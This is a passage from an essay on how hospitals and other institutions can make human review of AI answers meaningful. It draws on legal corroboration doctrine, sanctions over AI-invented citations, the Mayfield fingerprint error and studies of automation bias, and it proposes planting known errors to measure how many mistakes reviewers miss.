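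According to a *Harvard Law Review* comment, *Smith v. Arizona*, the ruling is likely to curtail the use of substitute experts significantly. Maine's highest court has already applied it to overturn a drug conviction that relied on a toxicologist's account of tests that other people had run (Ankney 2025, *Maine Supreme Judicial Court Vacates Conviction Based on Confrontation Clause*).

Neither Supreme Court case settles how involved a reviewer has to be. In *Bullcoming*, Justice Sotomayor wrote separately that the result might be different for a supervisor or reviewer with some personal connection to the test. She also wrote that the Court had not decided whether prosecutors could use a machine's raw output alone. In *State v. Kerr* (2025), an Arizona Court of Appeals case, an analyst explained that she sometimes joins a test midway after reading her colleagues' records. The judges thought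 this might well be a new issue, but the state hadn't raised it.

Very little of this applies legally to a person approving a machine's work. The Confrontation Clause protects defendants in criminal trials, and medical records made to treat a patient generally fall outside it. The Clause also requires cross-examination however reliable the evidence is, and the Court did not find that second-hand testimony is unreliable. Justice Kennedy, dissenting in *Bullcoming*, called it "a hollow formality" to require testimony from the analyst who had filled in the form. A hospital concerned only with getting doses right could agree with him.

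The reasoning in *Smith* carries over much better because it is a point about logic. Suppose the AI answer presents a figure as this morning's kidney result, and the pharmacist approves the dose because it fits that figure. If the AI system took the figure from last month's test, her approval is worth no more than Longoni's opinion would have been if Rast had lied. If she opens the chart and reads the result herself, she no longer depends on the AI system for it.

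Justice Ginsburg suggested something similar in a part of her *Bullcoming* opinion that only Justice Scalia joined. Because the laboratory had to keep the blood, Razatos could have retested it and testified about his own result. The pharmacist can usually do the equivalent by working out the dose from the chart.

Her managers are in a weaker position. A manager who tells a patient's family that the pharmacist checked the dose knows about that check only from the log, much as Longoni knew only what was in Rast's notes. He can describe the hospital's usual procedure from his own knowledge, and he can say what follows if the log is accurate.

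### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Lawyers have often signed papers that someone else drafted, and American federal courts have a written rule about what this commits them to. As Richmond (2025), in *Rule 11 Signature Requirement*, sets out, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a signature on every pleading, written motion and other paper. A lawyer who presents the paper to the court certifies several things about it, to the best of her knowledge and after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances":

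- She is not filing it for an improper purpose, such as delay.
- Its legal arguments have support in existing law, or there is a serious argument for changing the law.
- Its factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will after further investigation, and its denials are reasonable too.

A lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that she made a reasonable inquiry, not that her arguments will win or that every statement is true. If she signs a filing she hasn't read, her signature is a false statement even if the filing is perfect. A pharmacist's sign-off could work the same way if the hospital specified what inquiry it stands for.

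The signature still doesn't show that the inquiry took place. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a federal case in Wyoming, three lawyers signed motions that cited nine cases, eight of which did not exist. According to a summary of the February 2025 ruling by the law firm Ropes & Gray, an AI tool built by the lawyers' own firm had invented the cases, and the lawyers had not adequately reviewed the motions before signing. One of them, Rudwin Ayala, had drafted the motions. Law360's *Injury Attys Sanctioned Over AI-Hallucinated Case Citations* reports that the other two had signed without reviewing the documents at all. Nobody had checked the citations, though a reader who saw three names might have assumed that three people had.

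The judge fined Ayala $3,000 and revoked his permission to appear in the case, and fined the other two $1,000 each. Mondaq's *Signature Sanctions* stresses that those two had taken no part in the underlying litigation, and that the judge called the duty "nondelegable". Their lower fines make sense if Ayala, as the drafter, was more to blame for the invented cases, although the other two had done even less than he had as signers.

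Lawyers still commonly sign filings that others prepared. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) criticised a senior New York lawyer who had not read the cases in a junior colleague's memorandum but asked her local co-counsel to sign and file it. She fired the junior colleague after the memorandum was found to cite invented cases. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that, in a recent Delaware case, the judge found three lawyers in breach of the rules of professional conduct but fined only two. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility anyway. Receiving it late may explain why he wasn't fined, but it doesn't make his signature better evidence that someone had read the brief.

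Experts make the same mistake. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, which a federal district court in Minnesota decided in January 2025, the state was defending a law against election deepfakes. One of its experts, Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation, had used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help draft his declaration, which he signed under penalty of perjury. The declaration cited two articles that don't exist and gave the wrong authors for a third.

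Nobody seriously disputed that Hancock was qualified. He normally runs the citations in his academic papers through reference software, which would probably have caught the mistakes, but he didn't do so this time. He had edited the text, and said he had done so "extensively", according to a brief from the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2024), which represented the other side. The fake citations still stayed in. A long list of changes is therefore evidence that a reviewer worked on a text, but not that she checked the parts she left unchanged.

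Hancock stood by his conclusions. The judge accepted that the errors were unintentional and said she did not fault him for using AI for research. But she excluded the whole declaration because the citations had destroyed his credibility with the court, and she refused to let the state file a corrected one. She suggested that Rule 11 may now require lawyers to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and how they verified what it produced. A hospital could likewise ask the pharmacist how they verified any answer in the log.

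### The engineer's seal

American engineers work under a stricter rule than lawyers do. A licensed engineer puts a seal on drawings, and the ethics code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) forbids sealing any plan "not prepared under their direction and control". The NSPE describes this duty, usually called responsible charge, as taking an active part in the work from conception to completion, and says that reviewing finished drawings without being involved in producing them is not enough.

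Taken literally, the engineers' rule would exclude most expert review of AI answers. The pharmacist has no part in producing the 350 mg dose and sees only the finished answer. The rule is reasonable because the person who chose between two designs knows the weaknesses of both, while a later reader sees only the chosen one. But late review seems much less of a problem for a dose, which involves two or three decisions that the pharmacist can work out again in a few minutes, than for a bridge, which involves thousands of connected decisions.

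The NSPE's ethics board applied the duty to AI in its Case 24-02, about an imaginary engineer who used AI for two jobs. The engineer drafted a report on a groundwater contaminant with a chatbot and checked it carefully against the literature. The engineer also produced design drawings with an unfamiliar AI drafting tool, but gave them only a high-level review. The client found that dimensions in the drawings didn't line up and that safety features required by local regulations were missing. The board did not object to AI drafting as such, though it was concerned that the engineer had given the client's private data to the chatbot. It found that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge over the drawings, so the engineer, though licensed, had earned the right to sign only the report.

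### Whether the software lets anyone check

A reviewer can do only as much as the software allows. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to consider this when it decides which medical software to regulate. Under a 2016 law, a program that advises health professionals doesn't count as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that the program is meant to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

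The FDA's guidance, revised in January 2026, describes what a professional needs in order to review a software recommendation. The software or its labelling should state its purpose, intended users and intended patients. It should also explain in plain language how the software works, what data its developers used and how well it performed in testing. The professional should be able to see which facts about the patient went into the recommendation and which were missing. The guidance keeps software for urgent decisions under regulation because a professional who must act at once has no time to review the recommendation.

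An answer that gives only "350 mg every 48 hours" would do badly on this test. One that also links to the guideline and this morning's kidney result would do better, although the pharmacist still couldn't see how a large AI model had combined them.

The condition concerns how the vendor designs the software, not what its users do. A program could meet it even if every pharmacist clicked "approve" without opening any of the links. The FDA's point about time also applies outside emergencies. A pharmacist with 400 answers to get through in a shift may have no more time to review the basis of each one than a doctor in a resuscitation room, and the vendor's label would not show this.

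## Keeping the review independent of the answer

Suppose the pharmacist has enough time, opens the patient's chart and reads the guideline. She has already read the AI system's answer, which recommends a dose every 48 hours. If the guideline could mean either 48 or 72 hours for a patient like this one, she will probably read it as 48. The doctor then has two opinions in favour of 48 hours, but the pharmacist's is partly based on the AI system's.

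In law, corroboration is support from a source that does not depend on the original one. Courts have argued for centuries about when they need it and what counts as independent. Their rules differ mostly because courts worry about different possible faults in the original source. The rules are also useful to a hospital, which has to ask what could be wrong with an AI answer.

### What the second source guards against

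A Scottish court may not convict anyone on the word of one witness. In a treatise of 1800 the jurist David Hume, a nephew of the philosopher, wrote that nobody should be "convicted on the testimony of a single witness", however trivial the crime and however good the witness's character. The judges in the High Court of Justiciary's *Reference by His Majesty’s Advocate against CLB* (2023) quote him and still treat this as the basic rule. Hume thought any witness may be mistaken or lying, and he would rather let some guilty people go free than risk convicting someone on false testimony. The prosecution needs a second source for two essential facts: that the crime took place and that the accused committed it.

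The second source can be circumstantial evidence instead of another eyewitness. If one man swears he saw a stabbing, others can confirm it by describing the blood on the accused's clothes or how he suddenly fled. Hume thought such circumstances could be even better than a second eyewitness. The pharmacist's equivalent is a fact she finds for herself, such as this morning's kidney result.

English courts had no such general rule, but they distrusted certain witnesses, especially accomplices. An accomplice took part in the crime, so he can describe it accurately, and he has a motive to blame someone else. If he says the burglars came in through the pantry window, and the police find that window broken, they have confirmed that he knows about the burglary but not who was with him. In *R v Baskerville* (1916), the Court of Criminal Appeal therefore defined corroboration as "independent testimony"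 that tends to connect the accused with the crime. Alexi's *What constitutes corroboration in a sexual assault case?* excerpts a 1974 judgment in which the Saskatchewan Court of Appeal still relied on this definition.

An AI answer can resemble the accomplice's story. The pharmacist might confirm that the patient's weight, the multiplication and the name of the guideline are all right without learning whether 48 hours is the right interval.

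The Supreme Court of Canada applied *Baskerville* strictly in *Hubin v. The King* (1927). A girl had identified the accused's car, by its number plate and a cushion, as the one her attacker drove. The car and the cushion were real, but the Court held that they were not independent evidence against him because only the girl's word connected them with the crime. Similarly, an AI answer may cite a real guideline accurately and still be the only thing connecting that guideline with the patient.

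The same court later disapproved of *Baskerville*. According to the headnote in vLex's *R. v. Vetrovec; R. v. Gaja* (1982), the court found the law of corroboration too complex and technical, and left trial judges to decide whether to warn the jury about a particular witness.

In *Opper v. United States* and *Smith v. United States*, both decided in 1954, the US Supreme Court held that federal prosecutors cannot win a conviction based on an out-of-court confession unless independent evidence supports it. The Court was concerned that suspects may say things that aren't true, and that investigators eager for a result may colour suspects' statements. It required substantial independent evidence that the statement was trustworthy, although this evidence did not have to prove the crime by itself. In *Smith*, it added that sound law enforcement requires investigations that go beyond the words of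 the accused. Police who have a confession may see little reason to look further, and a pharmacist with a complete and well-written answer may feel the same.

In *Weiler v. United States* (1945), a perjury case, the Court would not let a jury convict on the word of a single uncorroborated witness. In such cases, one person's oath often contradicts another's. People who lose lawsuits might take revenge on honest witnesses by accusing them of lying, and honest people may remember the same event differently. England has a similar rule, and a case summary of *Regina v Cooper* quotes a 1914 judgment that requires "one witness and something else in addition". When a hospital's pharmacist and the AI system disagree about a dose, the hospital also needs evidence beyond their two answers.

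### Whether a witness can corroborate herself

Courts traditionally did not let witnesses corroborate themselves. In the 1889 Irish case *Regina v Coll*, the judge held that a witness's evidence "cannot be corroborated by proving statements to the same effect" that he made earlier. The Scottish writer John Burnett had explained in 1811 that the story still depends on the witness alone, even though showing that he told his friends the same thing makes him more believable.

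People who use AI can easily forget that repeated answers from one system are not independent. If the hospital asks the system the same question three times and gets 350 mg each time, the answer is less likely to be a random slip, so the repetition is useful. But the system could still be making the same mistake every time, such as confusing two units in which laboratories report kidney results. The explanation printed under the answer isn't independent evidence either, because it comes from the same system.

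Scotland has recently relaxed its rule on statements that a victim makes soon after a crime, which Scots lawyers call *de recenti* statements. Since 1938 its courts had treated such a statement only as a sign that the victim's account was consistent. Under a 1997 decision, *Smith v Lees*, a bystander's evidence of the victim's distress could corroborate her lack of consent, but not the sexual act itself.

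The 2023 ruling arose from a case in which two people saw and heard a woman come out of a flat in Inverness screaming that she had been raped. At trial, the judge told the jury, as the law then required, that her distress could not by itself corroborate penetration and that her words could not corroborate her account at all. The jury found the case not proven, which is a form of acquittal. The Lord Advocate, Scotland's chief prosecutor, then asked the High Court to reconsider the law. The Judiciary of Scotland's *Judgment Summaries* (2023) explain that an opinion of this kind does not reverse an acquittal.

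Seven judges overruled *Smith v Lees*. In their view, the older writers had required corroboration of the case as a whole, not each ingredient of the crime. Supporting evidence only had to confirm the eyewitness's account, and did not have to point to guilt by itself. The judges also thought the rules had become so technical that even very experienced judges misdirected juries. They reasoned that a bystander who hears the victim is "an independent reporter of what was said". They treated words cried out in distress as a continuation of the event, and so as real evidence, more like an injury than a story told later.

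The accused's lawyers had argued that people become distressed for many reasons, so distress was no more consistent with rape than with another assault. They also argued that the woman's words had only one source, no matter who repeated them. They warned of a "self-proving complainer" in a system where a bare majority of jurors could convict, and said any such change was a matter for Parliament.

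Commentators disagreed about how much the ruling changed. Fraser (2023), in *Criminal court*, thought it merely applied established principles. Barclay, in *Corroboration case is Lord Carloway's magnum opus*, was writing about the next ruling, which went further. Barclay describes a series of decisions under Lord Carloway, the senior judge, that narrowed the corroboration requirement in sexual cases. In 2011, Lord Carloway had recommended abolishing the requirement.

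Nine judges decided *References by His Majesty's Advocate against PG and JM* in October 2024. Carloway (2024) held for the majority that a prompt statement can corroborate the victim's account even if she showed no distress. The statement can corroborate both that the crime happened and who committed it.

Lady Paton dissented on identity. In her example, a petrol station employee runs out shouting that a gunman has robbed him, that the man's scarf slipped, and that it was a local man called Peter Smith. He is honestly mistaken, because the robber only looked like Smith. A customer on the forecourt hears him shout. The customer, the employee's distress and the empty till all support his claim that he was robbed. But only the employee saw the robber's face, so in Lady Paton's view the identification still comes from "one single source".

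Lord Pentland replied that the customer's evidence is separate from the employee's, and that it would be illogical to admit the same statement for one purpose but not another. He also pointed out that both sides accepted that words spoken during the crime could corroborate identity. Lord Boyd added that most victims of sexual crimes know their attackers. He asked whether the law should really let a child's words to her mother corroborate what happened but not that "Uncle Johnny" did it.

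Lady Paton seems to be right about honest mistakes. A prompt statement makes it less likely that the witness invented the story later or that his memory has drifted, but it doesn't correct what he saw wrongly. The customer would have heard the same name shouted whether or not it was the right one. Lord Boyd's point is a good reason to think such mistakes are rare in the cases that mattered most to the court, but it doesn't help the customer notice one. Most errors in AI answers are more like the employee's mistake than like a lie, so checking that the system gives the same answer again is a weak safeguard against them.

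### Four experts and the wrong fingerprint

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI. A computer searched the FBI's database, which covered tens of millions of people, and returned 20 candidates. An examiner concluded that the print belonged to one of them, Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner verified the match, and the head of their unit agreed.

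The FBI arrested Mayfield in May and held him for two weeks. A court-appointed expert examined the print and also decided it was his. On the same day, the Spanish police told the FBI they had matched the print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. The FBI later withdrew its identification and apologised.

The US Justice Department's Inspector General investigated the mistake and reported the findings in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006). The two men's prints were unusually similar, and a search of such a large database is likely to turn up close matches from the wrong people. After finding up to ten points of similarity, the examiners began to see further details in the blurred Madrid print that were actually only in Mayfield's clear print, which they had in front of them. They also explained away differences, for example by supposing that part of the Madrid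 print came from a separate touch.

The verifier knew from the start that a colleague had declared a match. The Spanish police also told the FBI in April that their own comparison was negative. The Inspector General criticised the laboratory for defending its conclusion instead of looking at the print afresh. The examiners did not know that Mayfield was a Muslim when they first matched the print, but the Inspector General thought that his religion, and the fact that he had once represented a convicted terrorist, probably made them less willing to reconsider the match later.

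Four qualified people agreed about the Madrid print, but the last three already knew the first examiner's conclusion when they studied it.

The FBI's computer selected candidates because their prints resembled the one from Madrid, so resemblance was only weak evidence that it had found the right man. Reviewers of AI answers face a similar problem. Training has made language models good at producing text that reads like a correct answer, so their wrong answers often read like correct ones too. A reviewer who approves an answer because it sounds right is relying on similarly weak evidence.

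### Hiding the answer from the reviewer

In blind verification, the second fingerprint examiner does not know what the first one concluded. She receives the two prints without her colleague's marks or notes and records her own conclusion before anyone compares the results. If the laboratory sends her only declared matches, she can guess her colleague's conclusion from being asked, so the laboratory also has to send other pairs, including some that do not match. After the Mayfield case, the FBI laboratory introduced blind verification for some kinds of case and told its examiners to record what they see in a crime-scene print before looking at a suspect's.

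A small experiment suggests how much an examiner's expectations can matter. In *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications*, Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron (2006) gave each of five experienced examiners a pair of fingerprints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier in a real case. The researchers said the prints were the pair from the Mayfield error. Three of the five now contradicted themselves and decided that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one stood by the original conclusion. Five people are very few, and the suggestion was unusually strong.

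The pharmacist can depend on the AI answer to different degrees:

| What the pharmacist does | What she still takes from the AI answer | Example of an error she could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the answer and finds it plausible | The patient's details, the dosing rule and the interval | Almost any error that reads well |
| Opens the sources it cites | The choice of sources | A newer guideline that it does not cite |
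| Finds the sources herself, after reading the answer | An expectation of what they will say | The wrong interval, where the guideline is ambiguous |
| Works out the dose before seeing the answer | Nothing | A mistake in the guideline or the chart |

Even in the last row, her work isn't fully independent of the AI system's, because both may use the same guideline and the same chart. If the chart's weight from last month is wrong, they will agree on a wrong dose. A second opinion adds less the more often it shares the first one's errors, whether or not one person saw the other's work. A second AI model may have learned from much of the same text as the first, so hiding the first model's answer from it removes only part of the dependence.

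The main objection to blind review is the time it takes. A pharmacist who works out every dose before seeing the AI answer spends as long as she would without the AI system, so the hospital may reasonably question the purchase. She also couldn't do it in the 72 seconds she has for each answer. The hospital could reserve blind review for dangerous drugs and a random sample of everything else. The software could also show her the question and the chart but hide the AI's dose and interval until she has entered her own.

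This works for a dose because she can write down the whole answer in a few seconds once she has worked it out. A lawyer can't write a second forty-page brief to check the first, but she can open each case it cites and note what the court decided before reading the brief's account of the decision. An engineer can likewise estimate the load on a beam before looking at the figure in an AI-written calculation.

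### When a follower's agreement counts

Philosophers disagree about whether someone who follows an expert adds any weight by agreeing with him. Goldman considers a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Let H be something the guru asserts. In Goldman's view, a follower's agreement adds support for H only if she is more likely to agree when H is true than when it is false:

P(she agrees | he asserts H, and H is true) > P(she agrees | he asserts H, and H is false)

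A slavish follower agrees with probability 1 whether the guru is right or wrong, so a thousand of them add no evidence beyond the guru's word. Goldman does not require complete independence, because a follower who would sometimes notice that the guru was wrong adds some evidence.

David Coady objects in *When Experts Disagree* (2006) that if a follower is good at recognising reliable people, her choice of guru is evidence that he is reliable. Lackey makes the related objection in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013) that most people who rely on someone else have reasons for choosing him, watch for signs that he is wrong, and would stop relying on him if he said something absurd. She calls this autonomous dependence and thinks that the agreement of such people can count, even if they all rely on the same source.

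Goldman's condition allows for Lackey's followers, who are not slavish in his sense because they are less likely to accept a false claim than a true one, at least when the false claim is absurd. Goldman and Lackey therefore disagree partly about how common slavish followers are, and Lackey is probably right that few people are that credulous.

Coady identifies real evidence, but it is about the source rather than the particular claim. Once the doctor knows that the pharmacist considers the AI system reliable, the pharmacist's 400th approval on that ground gives the doctor no further evidence.

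Goldman's condition is most useful when applied to one kind of error at a time. The FBI's verifier would surely have rejected two prints with obviously different patterns. He was much less likely to reject a very close non-match that a colleague had already accepted, which was the mistake he needed to catch. A pharmacist who reads the AI answer first would still refuse to approve 3,500 mg, so her approval is good evidence against a tenfold overdose. But it may be very weak evidence about whether the interval should be 48 or 72 hours.

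### Doctors who answered first

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) found in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* that making reviewers answer before they see the AI's answer did not improve the final answers. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing technique, and it is meant to prevent any bias from reading the AI's answer first.

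The researchers recruited 48 participants in Germany, whom they call physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Another 19 were residents, who still work under supervision, and 11 were experienced doctors. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had told participants that the system was 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations so that 90% were right in the first block of ten sounds, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

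Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the sound. The other half first gave their own answer and said how confident they were, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

Across both groups, final accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, every recommendation was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants were right exactly when they overrode the system. They did this 280 times out of 480 and followed the recommendation the other 200 times, a miss rate of 42%. Those who saw the recommendation first got 65% right, compared with 52% for those who answered first.

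The researchers had predicted that answering first would help, but they found no benefit. The results don't show that it does harm either, because each group had only 24 people, their scores varied widely, and accuracy over the whole experiment did not differ significantly between the groups.

Among the participants who answered first, unaided accuracy at hearing murmurs showed no significant decline across the four blocks. In the last block, their final answers could have been less accurate than their first answers only if they switched from right answers to the system's wrong ones more often than the reverse. Their confidence in their own answers fell faster than their trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

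After the experiment, only 6 of the 48 reported unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when asked directly about changes.

The researchers propose two ways to define successful oversight. Under the first, the person and the AI together must do better than the AI alone. Under the second, they must do no worse than the person alone. Oversight failed by at least one of these definitions in every block. Participants with AI advice were less accurate than the AI alone in the first block, and less accurate than people working unaided in the other three.

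The experiment has limits. The participants had no patient in front of them and no vital signs to check, and almost half had no professional experience. The system got worse quickly and always in the same order. The mismatched pictures also make it hard to say what caused the results in the last block. A real system might fail more subtly, which could make its errors even harder to notice.

### Why the order still matters

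A larger study in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 seems to contradict this result. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary by Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, where the study's lead author Orson Xu works, describes nearly 800 participants, from laypeople to primary care physicians, who diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning. Explanations written by a language model raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing explanation. But people, including physicians, deferred to the AI more when they saw its recommendation before forming a view, and the effect was particularly strong when an explanation came first.

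Part of the difference comes from what the studies measured. Deferring more to an AI system makes a doctor more accurate when the system is right and less accurate when it is wrong, so the order can change deference without much change in overall accuracy. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the last block of the heart-sound experiment, where every recommendation was wrong, the people who saw the recommendation first still deferred less.

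The kind of advice probably matters too. The heart-sound system gave one word, "normal" or "abnormal", while the skin tool could give a fluent explanation. A single word gives a reader little to look for, but someone who has read that a mole has an irregular border will look for one, much as the FBI's examiners looked for details of Mayfield's fingerprint in the Madrid print. Experience may also have mattered. In the skin study, medical students followed wrong advice more than experienced doctors did, and the heart-sound experiment included many students and few experienced doctors.

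Most importantly, having reviewers answer before they see the AI's recommendation protects only their first answer. When the participants in the heart-sound experiment recorded theirs, the AI system could not yet have influenced their judgement of that sound, so they had produced the independent evidence a court would look for. They then saw the recommendation and could replace their answer with it. Xu found that people defer more when they see the AI's view first, which is a good reason to collect a reviewer's answer early, but the heart-sound experiment shows why she should not then be able to discard it unnoticed.

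A hospital could therefore keep both answers. If the pharmacist enters 72 hours and the AI system gave 48, the software would store her figure and send the case to a colleague, who would see the patient's chart and both intervals but not be told which one came from the AI. Neither figure is the default, so the colleague has to find a reason in the chart or the guideline to prefer one.

The stored answers would also help the hospital notice a failing system. Suppose reviewers working alone classify 80% of heart sounds correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated to the system's. They would agree with the system on 74% of the sounds if it is right 90% of the time, but on only 20% if it is always wrong. A manager could see that drop in agreement in the log even if most of the reviewers had noticed nothing, as happened in the experiment.

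## How to measure the errors a reviewer misses

To measure how many bad answers the pharmacist approves, the hospital has to plant known errors among the answers she reviews. A drop in her agreement with the AI system doesn't show how many she approves.

### Planting errors in the queue

The hospital could run such a test without changing her working day:

1. Collect old AI answers about discharged patients that two senior pharmacists have separately checked and found sound.
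2. Introduce one material error into some of them, for example by changing the interval or deleting the sentence about kidney function. Leave the rest unchanged as controls.
3. Ask someone who didn't write the errors to confirm that each one matters, and that a reviewer with the patient's chart could find it.
4. Mix the altered answers and the controls into the ordinary queue without marking them, each with a copy of the chart as it stood at the time.
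5. Record whether the pharmacist approves, corrects or rejects each one, and why.
6. Stop every test answer before it reaches a ward, whatever she decides.

If the hospital can't guarantee the last step, it should run the test on a separate copy of the system, even though the reviewer will then know it is a test.

The planted errors should be rare. If the hospital adds 4 of them to the 400 answers in each shift, the share of bad answers rises only from 10% to about 11%, and after 25 shifts it has tested her on 100 errors. It could test her on 100 errors in one afternoon by making half the answers wrong, but she would soon start looking for the mistake in every answer, which she doesn't do on a normal day.

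The controls measure false alarms. When the reviewer rejects an ordinary answer, nobody knows whether she was wrong until someone else checks it. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) show how misleading a count of catches can be without a count of false alarms. They tested AI models that review medical notes written by other AI systems. Two of their designs flagged 40% to 42% of the notes that left out a fact, but also flagged 32% of the notes with nothing wrong. On another set of medical texts, adding an instruction to check for completeness raised detection from 88% to 97%, but it also raised false alarms from 53% to 73%, and the model was no better at telling good texts from bad ones. A hospital that tells its pharmacist to be more careful might get the same result, and would mistake it for an improvement if it counted only catches.

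The hospital also has to decide what counts as catching an error. Suppose the planted error is a wrong interval, and the reviewer rejects the answer because of a misspelt brand name. The patient is safe this time, but the reviewer hasn't found the planted error. Such cases are worth recording separately.

A harder choice is whether to tell her about the test. If she knows that today's answers are a test, she will probably do better than usual, so the hospital learns how well she can do rather than how well she usually does. If she doesn't know, the result is closer to daily work, but she may feel tricked when she finds out. A reasonable compromise is to tell all reviewers that the queue always contains a few test answers, without saying which. This may make them more alert. That is no problem as long as the tests continue, but a hospital that doesn't run such tests shouldn't rely on the measured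 miss rate.

### How many errors to plant

If the pharmacist catches 80 of 100 planted errors, her catch rate in the test is 80%. With a different 100 errors she would probably have scored a little higher or lower, so the hospital should report an interval as well. A common choice is the Wilson interval. If *p* is the share she caught, *n* is the number of planted errors and *z* is 1.96, the 95% interval is:

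(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

| Planted errors | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 20 | 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 100 | 80 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 400 | 320 | 80% | 76% to 84% |

A reviewer who catches all 20 planted errors could still have a miss rate of 16%. A hospital that plants five errors a year can identify a reviewer who approves everything, but it can learn little else about how often its reviewers miss errors.

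The formula treats every planted error as a separate trial. If ten pharmacists each see the same ten errors, the hospital has 100 results but only ten errors, and all ten pharmacists could miss the same well-hidden one. The hospital learns more from 100 different errors. Reviewers also talk to each other, so it should not reuse errors.

### What experts missed in experiments

The experiment closest to the pharmacist's job is a simulation that Biro and colleagues published in 2025. They asked 20 primary care doctors to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists as a typo in a drug's name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, a failure to recognise signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic emergency dismissed as a stomach bug.

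epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors missed each error in the AI-drafted messages. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that doctors missed the errors in two thirds of the flawed drafts on average, and that only one doctor addressed all four. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each flawed draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft and left the error in. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the drafts.

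*For the record* (2026), a review of research on AI note-taking in dentistry and health care, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those errors may have been easier to spot, because a misheard word often makes a sentence read strangely, while a language model's mistakes usually read well.

Biro's doctors edited drafts, so an error counted as caught only if they removed it. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured noticing an error separately from acting on it. They built an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had told them that "the assistant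 can be wrong", but not that some of the AI's scores were planted errors, each at least two points away from the original score.

The raters disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and with 10% of the AI scores that were about right. They caught larger errors more often, disagreeing with 29% of scores that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. A four-point error on this scale means showing a 5 in place of a 1 or the reverse, and the raters missed nearly half of these.

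The experts changed their own scores only 21% of the time when they saw a planted error, compared with 17% when the AI was about right. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their ratings. A rater who had already given the right score had no reason to change it when the AI disagreed, so this is less worrying than it sounds. But if a pharmacist doubts an answer and approves it anyway, the doctor still receives the wrong dose. The hospital should therefore count the wrong answers she approves, whether or not she noticed the errors.

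Ihsan Qazi and colleagues measured the harm from bad advice rather than a catch rate. They ran their trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 and published it in *NEJM AI* in 2026. According to the abstract of *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

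| Measure | Sound advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The averages appear to cover all six cases, including the three where both groups had sound advice. If so, the effect on the three flawed cases was probably larger than these differences suggest. The trial doesn't show that the training was useless. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that every participant had taken it, so nobody knows how untrained physicians would have done.

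In a reply, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that the effect resembles that of bad advice from any source. The experiment can't rule this out, because it compared bad AI advice only with good AI advice, not with a colleague's advice. Sánchez describes another experiment that supports their argument. Physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels.

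If they are right, teaching the pharmacist about the weaknesses of language models may not help much, because the problem is how people treat confident advice. The hospital could test this by planting the same errors in answers that she believes a junior colleague wrote. Her miss rate on AI answers matters either way, but if she misses just as many errors in the colleague's answers, replacing the AI system won't solve the problem.

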